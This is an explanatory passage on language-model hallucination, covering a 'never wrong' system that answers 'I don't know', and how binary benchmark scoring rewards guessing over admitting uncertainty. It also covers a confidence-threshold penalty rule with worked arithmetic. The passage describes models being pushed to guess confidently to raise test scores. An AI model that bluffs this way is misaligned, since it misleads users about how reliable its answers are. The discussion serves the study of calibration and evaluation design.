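A model that never makes a false statement is easy to build. Kalai and colleagues suggest a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. None of the theorems rules out such a system if "I don't know" doesn't count as an error. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, it does count as an error unless the ground-truth function f gives the same reply. In their discussion, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

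According to Kalai and colleagues, other researchers have proved that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

Common tests also discourage abstention. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability p then has an expected score of

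p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. Answering at 80% confidence loses one point on average, and answering at 95% gains half a point.

This rule rewards a model for abstaining at the right times, but doesn't guarantee that it will. A model that is 95% confident but right only 60% of the time will still answer. A reliable database avoids the problem for a fixed list of questions, but for open-ended prose somebody has to check the model's confidence against labelled examples, as conformal methods do.
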